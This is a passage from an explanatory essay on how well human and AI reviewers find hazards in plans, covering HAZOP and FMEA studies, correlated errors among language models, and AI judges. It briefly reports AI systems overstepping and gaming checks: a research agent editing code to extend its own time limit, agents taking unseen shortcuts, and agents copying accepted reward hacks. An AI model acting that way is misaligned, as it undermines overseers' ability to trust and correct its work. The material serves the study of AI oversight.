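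But the trial covers only what is in the copy. The copy has no nurses, so the trial won't show that the switch clashes with the drug round. If the reviewer forgot the spreadsheet, whoever builds the copy has probably forgotten it too. Engineers can seldom run such a trial at all, because they can't, for example, build a copy of a bridge to test.

### Writing the world model down

Some researchers want the checker to have an explicit world model, written in mathematics that people can inspect. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) describes this approach, which has three parts: a model of how an AI system's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification according to the model. Nobody has to trust the planner, because a plan without a proof doesn't go ahead, but somebody has to write the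 world model first.

An earlier sketch by davidad separates learning a world model from planning with it and from acting. In the discussion below the sketch, a commenter summarizes part of the proposal using a standard thought experiment, in which an AI has to put two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate without any other large effect. The commenter expects that people would need "a herculean effort" to build the model, which would have to range from quantum chemistry up to strawberries and plates.

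The model would consist of a set of models, to allow for uncertainty, and a plan would have to be acceptable under all of them. This is stricter than the averaging in Scientist AI. In the earlier T2 example, the average chance of an explosion was about 0.6 percent, but under the stricter rule it would count as 20 percent, the figure from the worse theory.

In 2023 the AI Objectives Institute, a nonprofit that hoped to develop the idea, listed building the world model among the unsolved problems. It suggested starting with the simplest version, a council of experts fairly similar to a HAZOP team. The experts would write down what they think will happen if a policy goes ahead, using simulations where these exist.

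Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on the larger idea since 2024, under the name Safeguarded AI. It originally planned to pay a team to develop specialized AI for the task. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), davidad explains that the agency dropped this part because general AI models had improved faster than expected and many of the necessary abilities would probably arrive without ARIA's help. He argues that the money would do more good if spent on tools for writing models and checking proofs.

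The program's new director, Nora Ammann, published a revised plan in May 2026. Ammann reports in *Safeguarded AI* that ARIA has moved £18 million from AI training to these tools. The original plan also aimed for an international consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper". Ammann now considers timely agreement less likely and puts more emphasis on making society resilient. The first applications will be in cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists eight new projects, worth £22 million, to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are correct.

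Ammann's reasons for starting with cybersecurity include its urgency and unusually good prospects for progress. Software is also the field where a world model comes closest to being complete, because reviewers can read the code and, for many properties, don't need to model anything outside the machine. There is also precedent in an American military program, where a small operating system with a mathematical proof of correctness withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a helicopter with people aboard.

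Ammann expects AI to make proofs much easier to produce, but not to remove the need to decide what they should assume. As AI takes over the search for proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people still need to check carefully. Ammann wants tools that would help by showing people hidden assumptions and awkward cases.

The plan's long list of possible applications includes combining health records. For the invented hospital, a proof might establish that the conversion never loses a record of an allergy, if both formats are described correctly. The proof would not cover the cancer ward's spreadsheet unless somebody had told the modelers about it. Ammann would add monitors that compare what happens with what the model predicts. If the laboratory's results stopped arriving after the old system was gone, a monitor should detect it, but doctors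 would already be waiting for the results by then.

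## How many hazards reviewers find

Even a reviewer who knows a plant well can miss hazards in it. The share of hazards that reviewers find, *d* in the earlier arithmetic, is hard to measure because nobody has a complete list of the hazards in a real design. Suokas (1988) pointed out in *Evaluation of the Quality of Safety and Risk Analysis* that people often criticized hazard analyses as incomplete, although hardly anyone had tested the methods scientifically.

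Researchers who test hazard analysis methods need a substitute for a complete list of hazards. *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis* describes three. Researchers can check whether separate teams analyzing the same system agree, compare a method's findings with those of other methods, or compare the findings with real accidents.

### Two hospital teams and the same two drugs

Shebl (2010), in *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, had two teams each carry out an FMEA on the use of vancomycin and gentamicin. These antibiotics can damage the kidneys or hearing, so staff have to check their levels in the patient's blood. The teams worked at two teaching hospitals in the same English health trust. Each team included a senior doctor, a senior nurse and a senior pharmacist, and they followed the same steps and ground rules.

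The two teams agreed well on how the hospitals used the drugs, from prescribing to monitoring. Each team then listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 appeared on both lists. None of the five failures that one team ranked highest were in the other team's top five. Of the teams' 65 recommendations, nine were common to both, such as training staff and introducing electronic prescribing.

The scores differed even more. A hospital that acted on every risk priority number of 168 or higher would have dealt with three of the first team's failures and 34 of the second team's. Shebl suspects that the members' jobs influenced what they found. The team with a laboratory manager treated laboratory analysis as a separate step, and the team with four pharmacists added two reviews by the pharmacy.

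It is possible to get a rough value of *d* from these lists, using a method that biologists use to count fish. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then catch some more and see how many have marks. Here, the second team's list is the second catch. The first team had found 17 of the 50 failures on it, which suggests that the first team found about 34 percent of all failures. The total would then be

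50 × 50 / 17 ≈ 147.

Together the teams listed 83 different failures, or 56 percent of that total.

The estimate of *d* assumes that the teams worked independently and that every failure was equally easy to find. Some failures are probably obvious to everybody, which makes the overlap larger and the estimate too high. If the teams had different specialties, the estimate may be too low. It also depends on how readily the researcher treats two differently worded descriptions as the same failure.

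Radiotherapy teams have had similar results. In *A bi-institutional multi-disciplinary failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA)*, two institutions using the same technique and equipment had only six of their top 20 failures in common. Different professions agreed somewhat better, with nine or ten in common. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, which covers lung radiotherapy at a British center, one person listed 34 failures. A team reviewing that list then removed two and added four.

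### What the hospital's own records showed

Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, tested the same two FMEAs in other ways. A researcher followed pharmacists around the wards for two weeks and saw much the same process that the teams had drawn. The researchers also asked 56 other staff to comment on the findings. Only three replied, all senior doctors, but one named important failures that both teams had missed, including not checking for allergies and not recording the patient's weight and age.

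The most direct test used the trust's incident reports. Between January 2006 and January 2009, staff reported 22 incidents within the scope of the study. The teams had foreseen 13 of them, or 59 percent. This is close to the 56 percent from the fish-counting method, but partly by luck, because with only 22 incidents the true share could easily be anywhere from about 40 to 77 percent.

Seven of the nine incidents that the teams missed were omitted doses. The other two were prescriptions for the wrong route (how the drug enters the body). One team had mentioned a missed dose, but only as a possible effect of an unclear change to a prescription. Applying the HAZOP guide word NO to the step of giving the drug would have produced "no dose" almost at once. With that addition, the teams would have foreseen 20 of the 22 incidents, or 91 percent. The value of *d* can therefore depend heavily on whether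 a reviewer thinks of one common type of failure.

Incident reports are also incomplete. Shebl and colleagues cite a comparison in which a reporting system contained only about 6 percent of the harmful events that researchers found in patients' records. Another study found that staff reported 1 percent of prescribing errors. Omitted doses may be common in the reports partly because they are easy to notice. Even if the teams foresaw 59 percent of reported incidents, they may still have foreseen a quite different share of unreported ones.

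Shebl and colleagues recommend that teams consult such records during the analysis. Doing so would probably have added omitted doses to the analysis, but nobody could then have used the same reports to test the result.

### HAZOP teams compared

*Automated HAZOP revisited* (Taylor, 2017) describes HAZOP as almost universally accepted, but there is less evidence about how much it finds than its popularity might suggest. The consultancy Process Improvement Institute says it has had two equally expert teams analyze the same unit at several sites. About 80 percent of their findings overlapped, and each team missed 5 percent of the major accident scenarios that the other found. By the reasoning used for the hospital teams, this puts *d* at about 95 percent for major scenarios.

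That is a very good result, but it comes from a firm whose business is leading HAZOPs and which has not published details of the experiment. The firm also says the result depends on several conditions, such as an experienced leader, expert members and accurate drawings. It says that when its studies met those conditions, the accidents that happened later had already appeared in the HAZOP report.

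The same firm estimates that 70 to 80 percent of major accidents happen during start-up, shutdown, maintenance and other non-routine work, and that more than 80 percent of the HAZOPs it has audited did not properly cover these periods. Suppose that 75 percent of major accidents begin in such periods, and that a team examines only normal operation but finds 95 percent of what can go wrong there. The team has then foreseen 0.25 × 95, or about 24 percent, of major accidents, so *d* is high for the operation it examined but low for the plant as a whole.

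The best-documented comparison is ASSURANCE, a European project that ran from 1998 to 2001. According to Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou (2000), in *ASSURANCE*, an earlier exercise with 11 teams had produced very large differences, but its organizers could not trace them to their causes in enough detail. For ASSURANCE, seven teams analyzed an ammonia storage site with a 15,000-metric-ton refrigerated tank, ten smaller pressurized tanks, and connections for ships, trucks and a pipeline. They received the same documents, visited the site for two days and questioned its staff. Each team chose its own methods, such as HAZOP, a checklist, or a diagram that works backward from an accident to its causes.

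Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002) report in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* that the seven teams described different scenarios in detail, but all identified the most important hazardous events. They agreed much more than the hospital teams did. One likely reason is that their question was narrower. They were looking for accidents that could cause damage beyond the site, and a large amount of ammonia can escape in only a limited number of ways. The hospital teams listed every kind of failure, large and small. The consultancy's teams also agreed more on major scenarios than on findings in general, which fits this explanation.

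However, the comparison could not have revealed an important event that all seven teams overlooked. Lauridsen and colleagues also warn against applying the result to accident prevention, because the methods differ greatly in how well they identify possible hazards and preventive measures.

The teams agreed far less on how likely the accidents were and how far the ammonia would spread. Their estimates for a break in the connection between a truck and its unloading arm ranged from once in about 480 years to once in nearly 7 million years. For a ruptured ship's tank, the distance at which ammonia would still reach 6,200 parts per million ranged from 65 meters to 10 kilometers. But nearly all the teams that calculated probabilities agreed on which events were the most and least likely. A reviewer may therefore be quite good at identifying and ranking the worst hazards but poor at judging whether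 a risk is small enough to accept.

Teams may underestimate how uncertain they are. In an earlier European exercise on system reliability, individual teams gave margins of error much narrower than the spread among the teams' results.

Reviewers miss some hazards because the work is so long. *Risk Assessing the Risk Identification Process* (Turner, 2019) breaks a HAZOP-style study into 25 steps, some of which the team repeats hundreds or thousands of times. Wrong diagnosis appears most often in Turner's list of ways the steps could fail. If a team has a 98 percent chance of getting each of 200 worksheet entries right, it will make four mistakes on average and has less than a 2 percent chance of making none. In *HAZOP failure* (2013), Colin Feltoe, a safety consultant in New Zealand, holds the leader mainly responsible for the quality of a HAZOP but adds that deficiencies in the organization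 can also spoil the result.

### Why nobody knows the total

A hazard can exist for decades without causing an accident. A review that missed the danger of excess cooling would have looked good until the reactor at the British dye factory exploded. If a team finds a hazard and the designers remove it, the accident never happens, so accident records don't show that the team was right.

It is also unclear what counts as one hazard. For the invented reactor, one team could list "cooling fails" as a single entry, while another could list failures of the pump, the control valve, the hand valve and the strainer separately. A team that splits hazards more finely will have a longer list even if it knows no more about the plant.

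Siddique (2026) adds in *The Competence Shadow* that experts can disagree without anyone being wrong. Five experienced engineers would draw five different fault trees of the same system. A hazard's severity also depends on where people use the system. An unexpected arm movement by a humanoid robot may be minor in a supervised factory cell but critical in the home of someone with dementia. Siddique concludes that nobody can confirm, before a system is in use, that an analysis has found every failure that could lead to harm.

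In ASSURANCE, too, Lauridsen and colleagues could measure how much the teams' numbers varied but could only describe differences in completeness, by listing the events each team had included. Such lists are still useful. In *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, Taylor argues that analysts should know which types of hazard they have found and which they have not investigated. The hospital teams could have checked their lists by type and noticed that neither included a missed dose.

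### Tests of AI reviewers

Early tests of language models mostly measured how much of the output was useful or correct. Siddique cites a study by Diemert and Weber in which 64 percent of a model's responses to hazard analysis questions contained useful information. Qi and colleagues had four models carry out HAZOPs, and between 19 and 37 percent of their scenarios made sense. In another study, experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 produced for an STPA.

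These figures are out of date, since current models are far more capable. They also don't measure *d*. A reviewer that names only one hazard, a real one, out of a hundred scores 100 percent by this standard, while one that names all hundred along with fifty false ones scores 67 percent. The second reviewer is much better for someone worried about missed hazards, as long as there is time to weed out the false ones.

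Engineers are now trying to improve the models' results with better instructions. In *AI-assisted HAZOP*, Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) had a language model analyze a portable system for producing drinking water. They divided the work into steps and gave the model examples to follow, and people who knew the system then judged the coverage, accuracy and usefulness of the results. The study, prepared for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, treats the model as an aid in the early stages of a HAZOP. Experts can identify wrong items on a list and add hazards they know about, but they can't tell whether the list is missing a hazard they haven't thought of either.

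In Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, a language model carries out an STPA inside a program that makes it harder to skip anything. For every command in the control structure, the program creates a blank for each of the four kinds of unsafe control action. The model must either fill in the blank or explain why that kind doesn't apply. This is a good way to prevent forgetfulness, which is a problem in meetings that last for weeks. But the model can still fill a blank with something useless, and if it leaves a command out of the control structure, the program won't create any blanks for that command.

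Tetteh and colleagues then had the tool analyze its own design. They had already drawn up 29 safety principles for tools of this kind, such as keeping a record of every call to the model and not inventing safety standards, and they counted how many appeared in the analysis. A strong pair of models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4, produced 26 of the 29, while a weaker pair produced 15.

The gap suggests that a reviewer's *d* depends a lot on the model. But 26 out of 29 doesn't establish a 90 percent detection rate for hazards in general, because the same researchers wrote the list and built the tool, the models' instructions already included the principles, and a program checked for each principle by searching for certain wording. The program's results agreed only moderately with those of a language model acting as judge. The researchers also report that an earlier, more impressive result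 disappeared when they repeated the test under stricter conditions.

The study also shows that measured agreement between analyses depends heavily on how one decides whether two hazards are the same. When the tool first compared analyses by two models, it reported total disagreement because the models had given the same controllers different names. A later version compared the words in each entry and found some matches. Comparing the meanings of the entries raised the match rate by a further 43 to 61 percentage points. The estimate of *d* in the hospital study depends on similar decisions. It would have risen from 34 to 50 percent if a more generous reader had matched 25 of the failures instead of 17.

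None of these tests compares an AI reviewer's findings with accidents that happened later. Such a comparison would be fairly easy to start, because many old HAZOP drawings and accident reports still exist. But the model's training data may include accounts of the accident, so the best cases would be accidents with no public account.

### When people start from an AI draft

A company may prefer to have a model write the first draft of a hazard analysis and an engineer review it. Siddique argues that the draft can lower the engineer's own *d*, for four reasons. The draft suggests what kinds of hazard to think about. Checking its entries takes time that could have gone into looking for other hazards. Engineers may doubt a hazard that the model didn't mention. And managers who see a draft appear in minutes may allow less time for the whole analysis.

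Siddique treats these effects as factors that multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an engineer working alone finds 60 percent of hazards and the model finds 50 percent. If they work separately, miss hazards independently of each other and then combine their lists, they find

1 − (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.5) = 80 percent.

If the engineer starts from the draft and each of the four effects reduces the engineer's share by a fifth, the engineer finds 0.6 × 0.8⁴, or about 25 percent. The combined list then contains about 62 percent, barely more than the 60 percent the engineer would find alone. If each effect reduces the share by 30 percent instead, the combined list falls to 57 percent, and the company would have done better without the model.

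This is a theory, and nobody has measured the four factors for hazard analysis. Siddique's figure that engineers spend 60 to 70 percent of their effort checking the draft is an estimate. In a related field experiment with 758 consultants, AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. Today's models can do many more tasks, so the result might be different now.

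The remedy takes little effort in any case. The engineer can analyze the design first and then ask the model what is missing, or the two can work separately until both finish. Likewise, a reviewer of an AI plan should probably write its own list of hazards before reading the planner's.

### Watching agents at work

Reviewers who check an AI agent's actions one at a time face a different problem, because they see far more harmless actions than harmful ones. Suppose that one action in 1,000 is harmful, and that a reviewer catches 90 percent of the harmful actions but also objects to 1 percent of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 actions, the reviewer correctly stops 90 and wrongly stops 999. About eleven of every twelve alarms are false, and a person who handles them may soon start approving everything. The miss rate is therefore of little use for judging such a reviewer without the false alarm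 rate.

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) studied a computational biology laboratory where scientists test AI agents on ordinary research tasks. Sometimes an agent appeared to have finished a task but had taken a shortcut or used misaligned data. The scientists found these cases by examining records of the agents' actions, which takes much longer than looking at the result. Passi and Singh expect failures to become rarer as agents improve, but think the remaining ones may be harder to notice because people stop looking carefully.

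In 2024, for example, the company Sakana AI tested a system that carried out scientific research. When some of its experiments ran over their time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Someone who saw only the finished experiment could easily have missed this. A reviewer who saw the proposed edit would have needed to know that the limit was there for a reason.

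### What a clean review is worth

When a reviewer finds nothing wrong with a plan, either the plan is safe or the reviewer missed something. Which is more likely depends on the planner as well as the reviewer. In the simplest case, a plan contains at most one serious hazard, and the reviewer never raises a false alarm. A clean review then multiplies the odds that the plan is hazardous by 1 − *d*, where *d* is the probability that the reviewer finds a hazard that is present.

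The three values of *d* in this table come from the tests described above: one hospital team compared with the other, both teams compared with incident reports, and the consultancy's claim about major scenarios. They measure different things, so they serve only as examples of low, middling and high values.

| Chance of a serious hazard before review | After a clean review, *d* = 34% | After a clean review, *d* = 59% | After a clean review, *d* = 95% |
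|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 4% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 40% | 29% | 5% |
| 90% | 86% | 79% | 31% |

A careful planner might belong in the top row and a planner that ignores side effects in the bottom one. If the best of these reviewers gives the careless planner's plan a clean review, the plan still has a 31 percent chance of a serious hazard, three times the chance in the careful planner's plan before any review. The reviewer would have to find almost 99 percent of hazards for a clean review to lower the careless planner's chance to 10 percent.

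The number of hazards a review finds also indicates how many it missed. If a reviewer finds a share *d* of the hazards and reports *F* of them, about *F*(1 − *d*)/*d* remain. A hospital team that finds 34 percent of hazards and reports 50 has therefore missed about 97. The hospital could fix all 50 and still have most of its hazards left, although the remaining ones might be less serious.

All of this requires a value of *d* for the particular reviewer and kind of plan. A developer could estimate it by planting known hazards in test plans and counting how many the reviewer finds. For the hospital's move to new software, someone might remove the allergy warnings from one plan and set the wrong unit for doses in another. A precise estimate takes many tests. A reviewer that finds 15 of 20 planted hazards could have a true rate from about 53 to 89 percent. To show with 95 percent confidence that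 it finds at least 95 percent of hazards, a reviewer would have to find all of 59 planted hazards.

Such a test could also include harmless plans, to measure false alarms. But it may overstate how many hazards reviewers find, because it only includes hazards that someone has already thought of. A test written at T2 Laboratories, for example, could not have included the second reaction, because nobody there knew about it.

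## Whether planner and reviewer miss the same hazards

A reviewer may be worse at finding the hazards a planner leaves in a plan than at finding hazards planted deliberately, because the planner and reviewer may find the same hazards hard to see.

Suppose that planner and reviewer each miss a hazard with probability *p*. Let *r* be the correlation of their misses, which is 0 if they miss hazards independently and 1 if they miss exactly the same ones. The probability that both miss a hazard is

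*p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*).

The first term is the overlap that would occur by chance, and the second is what shared errors add. With *p* = 0.2:

| *r* | Both miss the hazard | Share of the planner's missed hazards that the reviewer finds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.2 | 7% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

So at *r* = 0.5, a reviewer that finds 80 percent of hazards in a test finds only 40 percent of the hazards the planner missed.

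Shared errors also affect the claim that a planner may ignore side effects. If the two miss hazards with different probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, both miss one with probability

*p*₁*p*₂ + *r* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If a careless planner misses 80 percent of hazards and a reviewer misses 20 percent, both miss 16 percent of hazards at *r* = 0, compared with 4 percent for a careful planner and the same reviewer. The careless planner and the reviewer can never both miss more than 20 percent, because the reviewer catches the rest. If the careful planner's misses correlate with the reviewer's at 0.5, both miss 12 percent, so the careful planner's advantage shrinks to less than a factor of two. If the careful planner misses exactly what the reviewer misses, it catches nothing that the reviewer would miss. Shared errors therefore reduce the benefit of a careful planner as well as the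 benefit of a reviewer.

### Twenty-seven programs for one job

Software engineers have worried about shared errors since the 1970s because of a technique called N-version programming. Several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, a few fairly reliable programs make a very reliable system.

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) is the best-known test of that assumption. They gave the same specification to students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, and told them not to discuss it with each other. The program had to determine from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, using 15 conditions. Many of these were geometric, such as whether a set of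 points fits inside a circle of a given radius. Nine students in Virginia and 18 in California produced working programs, each of which had to pass 200 random test cases.

Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random cases and compared their results with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests. They counted a program as failing a case if any of its 241 results differed. Six programs never failed, and the worst still got 99 percent of cases right.

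To test independence, they took each program's own failure rate, *p*₁ to *p*₂₇, and calculated how often two or more would fail together by chance. The probability that none fails on a given case is

*P*₀ = (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*₂₇).

They used a similar method to calculate *P*₁, the probability that exactly one program fails. The chance of a joint failure is then 1 − *P*₀ − *P*₁, or about 126 cases in a million. The actual number was 1,255, about 100 standard deviations above the expected number, when 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99 percent confidence. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

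About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. Several students checked whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them. The points are in line if the angle is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of these cases. The shared faults involved programs from both universities. Under a standard that grades independence by who employs the reviewer, as IEC 61508 does, these students would have counted as highly independent. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group also shared several faults with others.

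### The dispute

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three former students attacked the experiment for years. Knight and Leveson quote their objections and answer each one in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

One objection was that a UCLA study of six programs in six languages had obtained different results. The programmers in that study removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair was identical. Knight and Leveson replied that identical faults are the wrong thing to count, because two programs with different faults can still fail on the same input. They found no sign that the UCLA study had tested whether the programs failed independently.

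The critics also called the students' programming casual and the 200 acceptance cases inadequate. But the programs failed 0.07 percent of the time on average, while those in an earlier UCLA experiment failed 27 percent of the time, though on cases that may have been deliberately difficult. They also complained that the six-page specification left little room for diversity, compared with UCLA's 64-page one. Knight and Leveson answered that the longer document prescribed algorithms, which made the programs more alike.

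The evidence favors Knight and Leveson in the argument about independence. A NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities supported the same conclusion, and one of their critics, John Kelly, took part in it. But Knight and Leveson's conclusion was modest. They had tested one small program, and they never said that the technique was useless. In their data, single programs failed about 17 times as often as groups of three.

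In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI. They combined five coding agents, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the acceptance test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with an expected 115. Among pairs of programs that came from different agents and had each failed at least once, 55 percent failed on exactly the same cases.

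The most common mistake was again in geometry. To find out whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three. When the points form a long, flat triangle, a much smaller circle can contain them without touching all three. Voting reduced failures here too, from an average of 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. The worst group still failed 419 times, because voting can't correct a mistake that most programs in the group make.

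### Why separate teams make the same mistakes

When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts of the problem were hardest, the answers were "surprisingly similar". Differences in difficulty are enough to produce a high correlation, even if the reviewers have never met and learned their trade in different places. Say that four fifths of hazards are easy, and each reviewer misses 5 percent of them, while the rest are hard, and each misses 80 percent. Each reviewer then misses 20 percent overall. Both miss

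0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 13 percent,

which corresponds to *r* = 0.56.

Shared training can also lead planner and reviewer to miss the same hazards. Engineers who learned from the same textbooks leave out the same special cases, and AI developers train their models on much of the same text. Flaws in a shared specification can have the same effect. Knight and Leveson had corrected their specification beforehand, but Ron and colleagues traced some joint failures to an ambiguous instruction about angles. A bridge designer and a Category 3 checker face this risk too, because both work from the same approval in principle.

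### Whether language models err together

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second set, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so even models that erred independently would agree more often than random choice predicts.

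In both sets, more accurate models agreed more in their errors, even when they came from different companies. In the smaller set, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed 13 to 14 percentage points more often. Sharing a developer added only about two points. Part of the effect could come from faulty answer keys, since good models will agree on a right answer that the key marks as wrong.

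Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a different method and also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in the same group that came from other developers. Their measure takes the observed agreement between two models, subtracts the agreement expected from their accuracy alone, and divides by the largest value that difference could take.

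These studies used quiz questions, and the second also used older models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested whether AI judges can tell which of two responses is better, which is closer to reviewing. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92 percent of the time on average, and their errors had a correlation of 0.56. The formula implies that when one was wrong, another was too about 60 percent of the time. On a dataset about safe and unsafe responses, they were right only 71 percent of the time, and the correlation was 0.60.

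More judges add less than one might think. If *n* judges have an average correlation *r*, they carry about as much independent information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

judges whose errors are unrelated. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.39 for nine AI judges, which makes them worth about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 5 percent of the items.

One study found, by contrast, that stronger models had more distinctive failures. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. Here too, programs failed together far more often than chance would predict, especially on extreme inputs. The stronger models' failures may have been more distinctive because most of the other models in the study were weaker. Hossain and colleagues also found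 almost no correlation (0.07) between the errors of leading models and those of small open-weight ones. So a strong model may fail in similar ways to other strong models but differently from weak ones.

### Errors planted in scientific papers

None of these studies used hazards or plans. Tetteh and colleagues, whose tool carries out an STPA, did test models from five vendors on hazard analysis. They report that thoroughness varied more than threefold, but that doesn't show whether the models missed the same hazards.

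The nearest substitute is probably the review of scientific papers, where a reviewer also has to find what is wrong with a finished document. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93.

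This is encouraging, because other systems or settings caught 22 errors that the best system missed. But if the eleven systems and settings that Litvak lists had missed errors independently, all eleven would have missed a given error only about once in 6,500. They all missed seven out of 100. Litvak had created each of those seven by deleting information rather than inserting a mistake. For example, Litvak removed one paper's statement that it reported every measure the researchers had taken, and no system flagged the omission. The two hospital teams that overlooked missed doses had similarly failed to consider an omission. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, and used an AI judge to match the systems' comments to the planted errors, with only spot checks by hand.

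*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) found correlations of 0.2 to 0.54 between ten AI reviewers of astrophysics papers. Two of the best had a correlation of 0.27 overall, but only about 0.04 on errors in citations and numbers. If the planner and reviewer each miss 20 percent of hazards (*p* = 0.2), a correlation of 0.27 would let the reviewer find about 58 percent of what the planner missed. But in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), human scientists found that three AI reviewers of the same paper often made much the same criticisms.

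### When a model judges its own work

A reviewer may also see a problem but judge it too leniently because the plan resembles its own work. *UDA* (2025) compared the scores models gave their own answers with the scores from other judges. The difference ranged from −38 to +90 percent, so some models underrated themselves. A positive difference doesn't prove bias. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) points out that a good model's answers may really be better, so researchers have to separate quality from favoritism.

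Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the answers of 39 others as right or wrong without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own. The researchers knew how accurate each of the 39 models was, and after they controlled for this, the correlation between marks and similarity was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

Kim and colleagues suggest a simple mechanism that doesn't require a model to favor its own work. A judge that mistakes a wrong answer for the right one will mark it correct when another model gives it. Similarly, a reviewer that would have exported the hospital's records on Friday evening may see no problem with a plan that does so. But marking an answer right or wrong is a different task from listing what could go wrong, and a reviewer that must fill in a HAZOP worksheet may be less likely to approve a plan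 without scrutiny.

Models can also pick up faults from each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments on programming tasks, in which 94 percent of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly all the cheats, 34 percent of the agents that saw them still cheated.

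### What makes a reviewer different, and what it costs

Another copy of the planner's model is the cheapest second reviewer, but it probably adds little. Litvak ran the same models three times on each paper, and the repeats found no additional errors. Changing the instructions doesn't seem to help much either. When Nogueira and colleagues asked models for step-by-step reasoning or for unconventional solutions, the resulting programs failed on much the same inputs.

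Using another developer's model helped more in that study. A vote among five programs from the same model achieved 24 percent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and a vote among programs from different models achieved 44 percent. But for leading models used as judges, Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between models from different companies and 0.40 among three Google models, so using another company's model guarantees little independence.

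A weaker model may differ more. Combining the averages from that study gives a rough comparison of two possible partners for a judge that is wrong 8 percent of the time:

| Second judge | Its error rate | *r* with the first | Both wrong | Second wrong when the first is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another leading model | 8% | 0.56 | 4.8% | 4% |
| Small open-weight model | 34% | 0.07 | 3.6% | 33% |

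The weak model shares slightly fewer errors with the first judge, but it also disagrees with a third of that judge's correct decisions. Someone would have to sort through those objections.

Developers could also measure which models differ. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compressed 38 models' answers to open-ended questions to measure how much structure they shared. Two texts share a lot of structure if they compress together to little more than the size of one alone. Pairs of models with the most different structure had 48 percent less correlated failure on other tests than the most similar pairs. Differences in the meaning of their answers didn't predict correlated failure. The relationship with structure is fairly weak, so a large difference would justify testing a pair of models but wouldn't be enough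 to trust it.

A specialized tool can cost far more than another general model. Refine.ink, a commercial tool in Litvak's test, added more to the best single model's findings than any other system, but it cost about $50 per paper, or nearly $9 for each error it caught, compared with about four cents for the leading models.

A hazard review should normally list every hazard that any reviewer finds and check the list afterward, because a majority vote discards hazards that only one reviewer notices. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84 percent of questions, and the best single model was right on 91 percent. But for 98 percent of the questions, at least one of the models was right.

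Giving the reviewer **other information** can reveal hazards that changing the model would not. If one hazard in ten depends on information that neither planner nor reviewer has, such as the cancer ward's spreadsheet, both will miss about a tenth of hazards however different they are. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) makes this argument about AI that reviews computer code. A model from another developer has partly different blind spots, but without a specification it can only compare the code with itself, and can't detect what someone forgot to ask for. Someone has to collect the extra information, and if the planner receives the same file, planner and reviewer will share any mistakes in it.

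**Human experts** can supply facts that nobody has written down, and they can differ widely from each other, as the two hospital teams did. But language models learn from what people write, so they may well share misconceptions that are common among engineers. The studies of correlated errors described here mostly compare models with models, and give no value of *r* for a chemist and an AI reviewer looking at the same plant. An expert team is also expensive, since a single HAZOP can take hundreds of person-hours.

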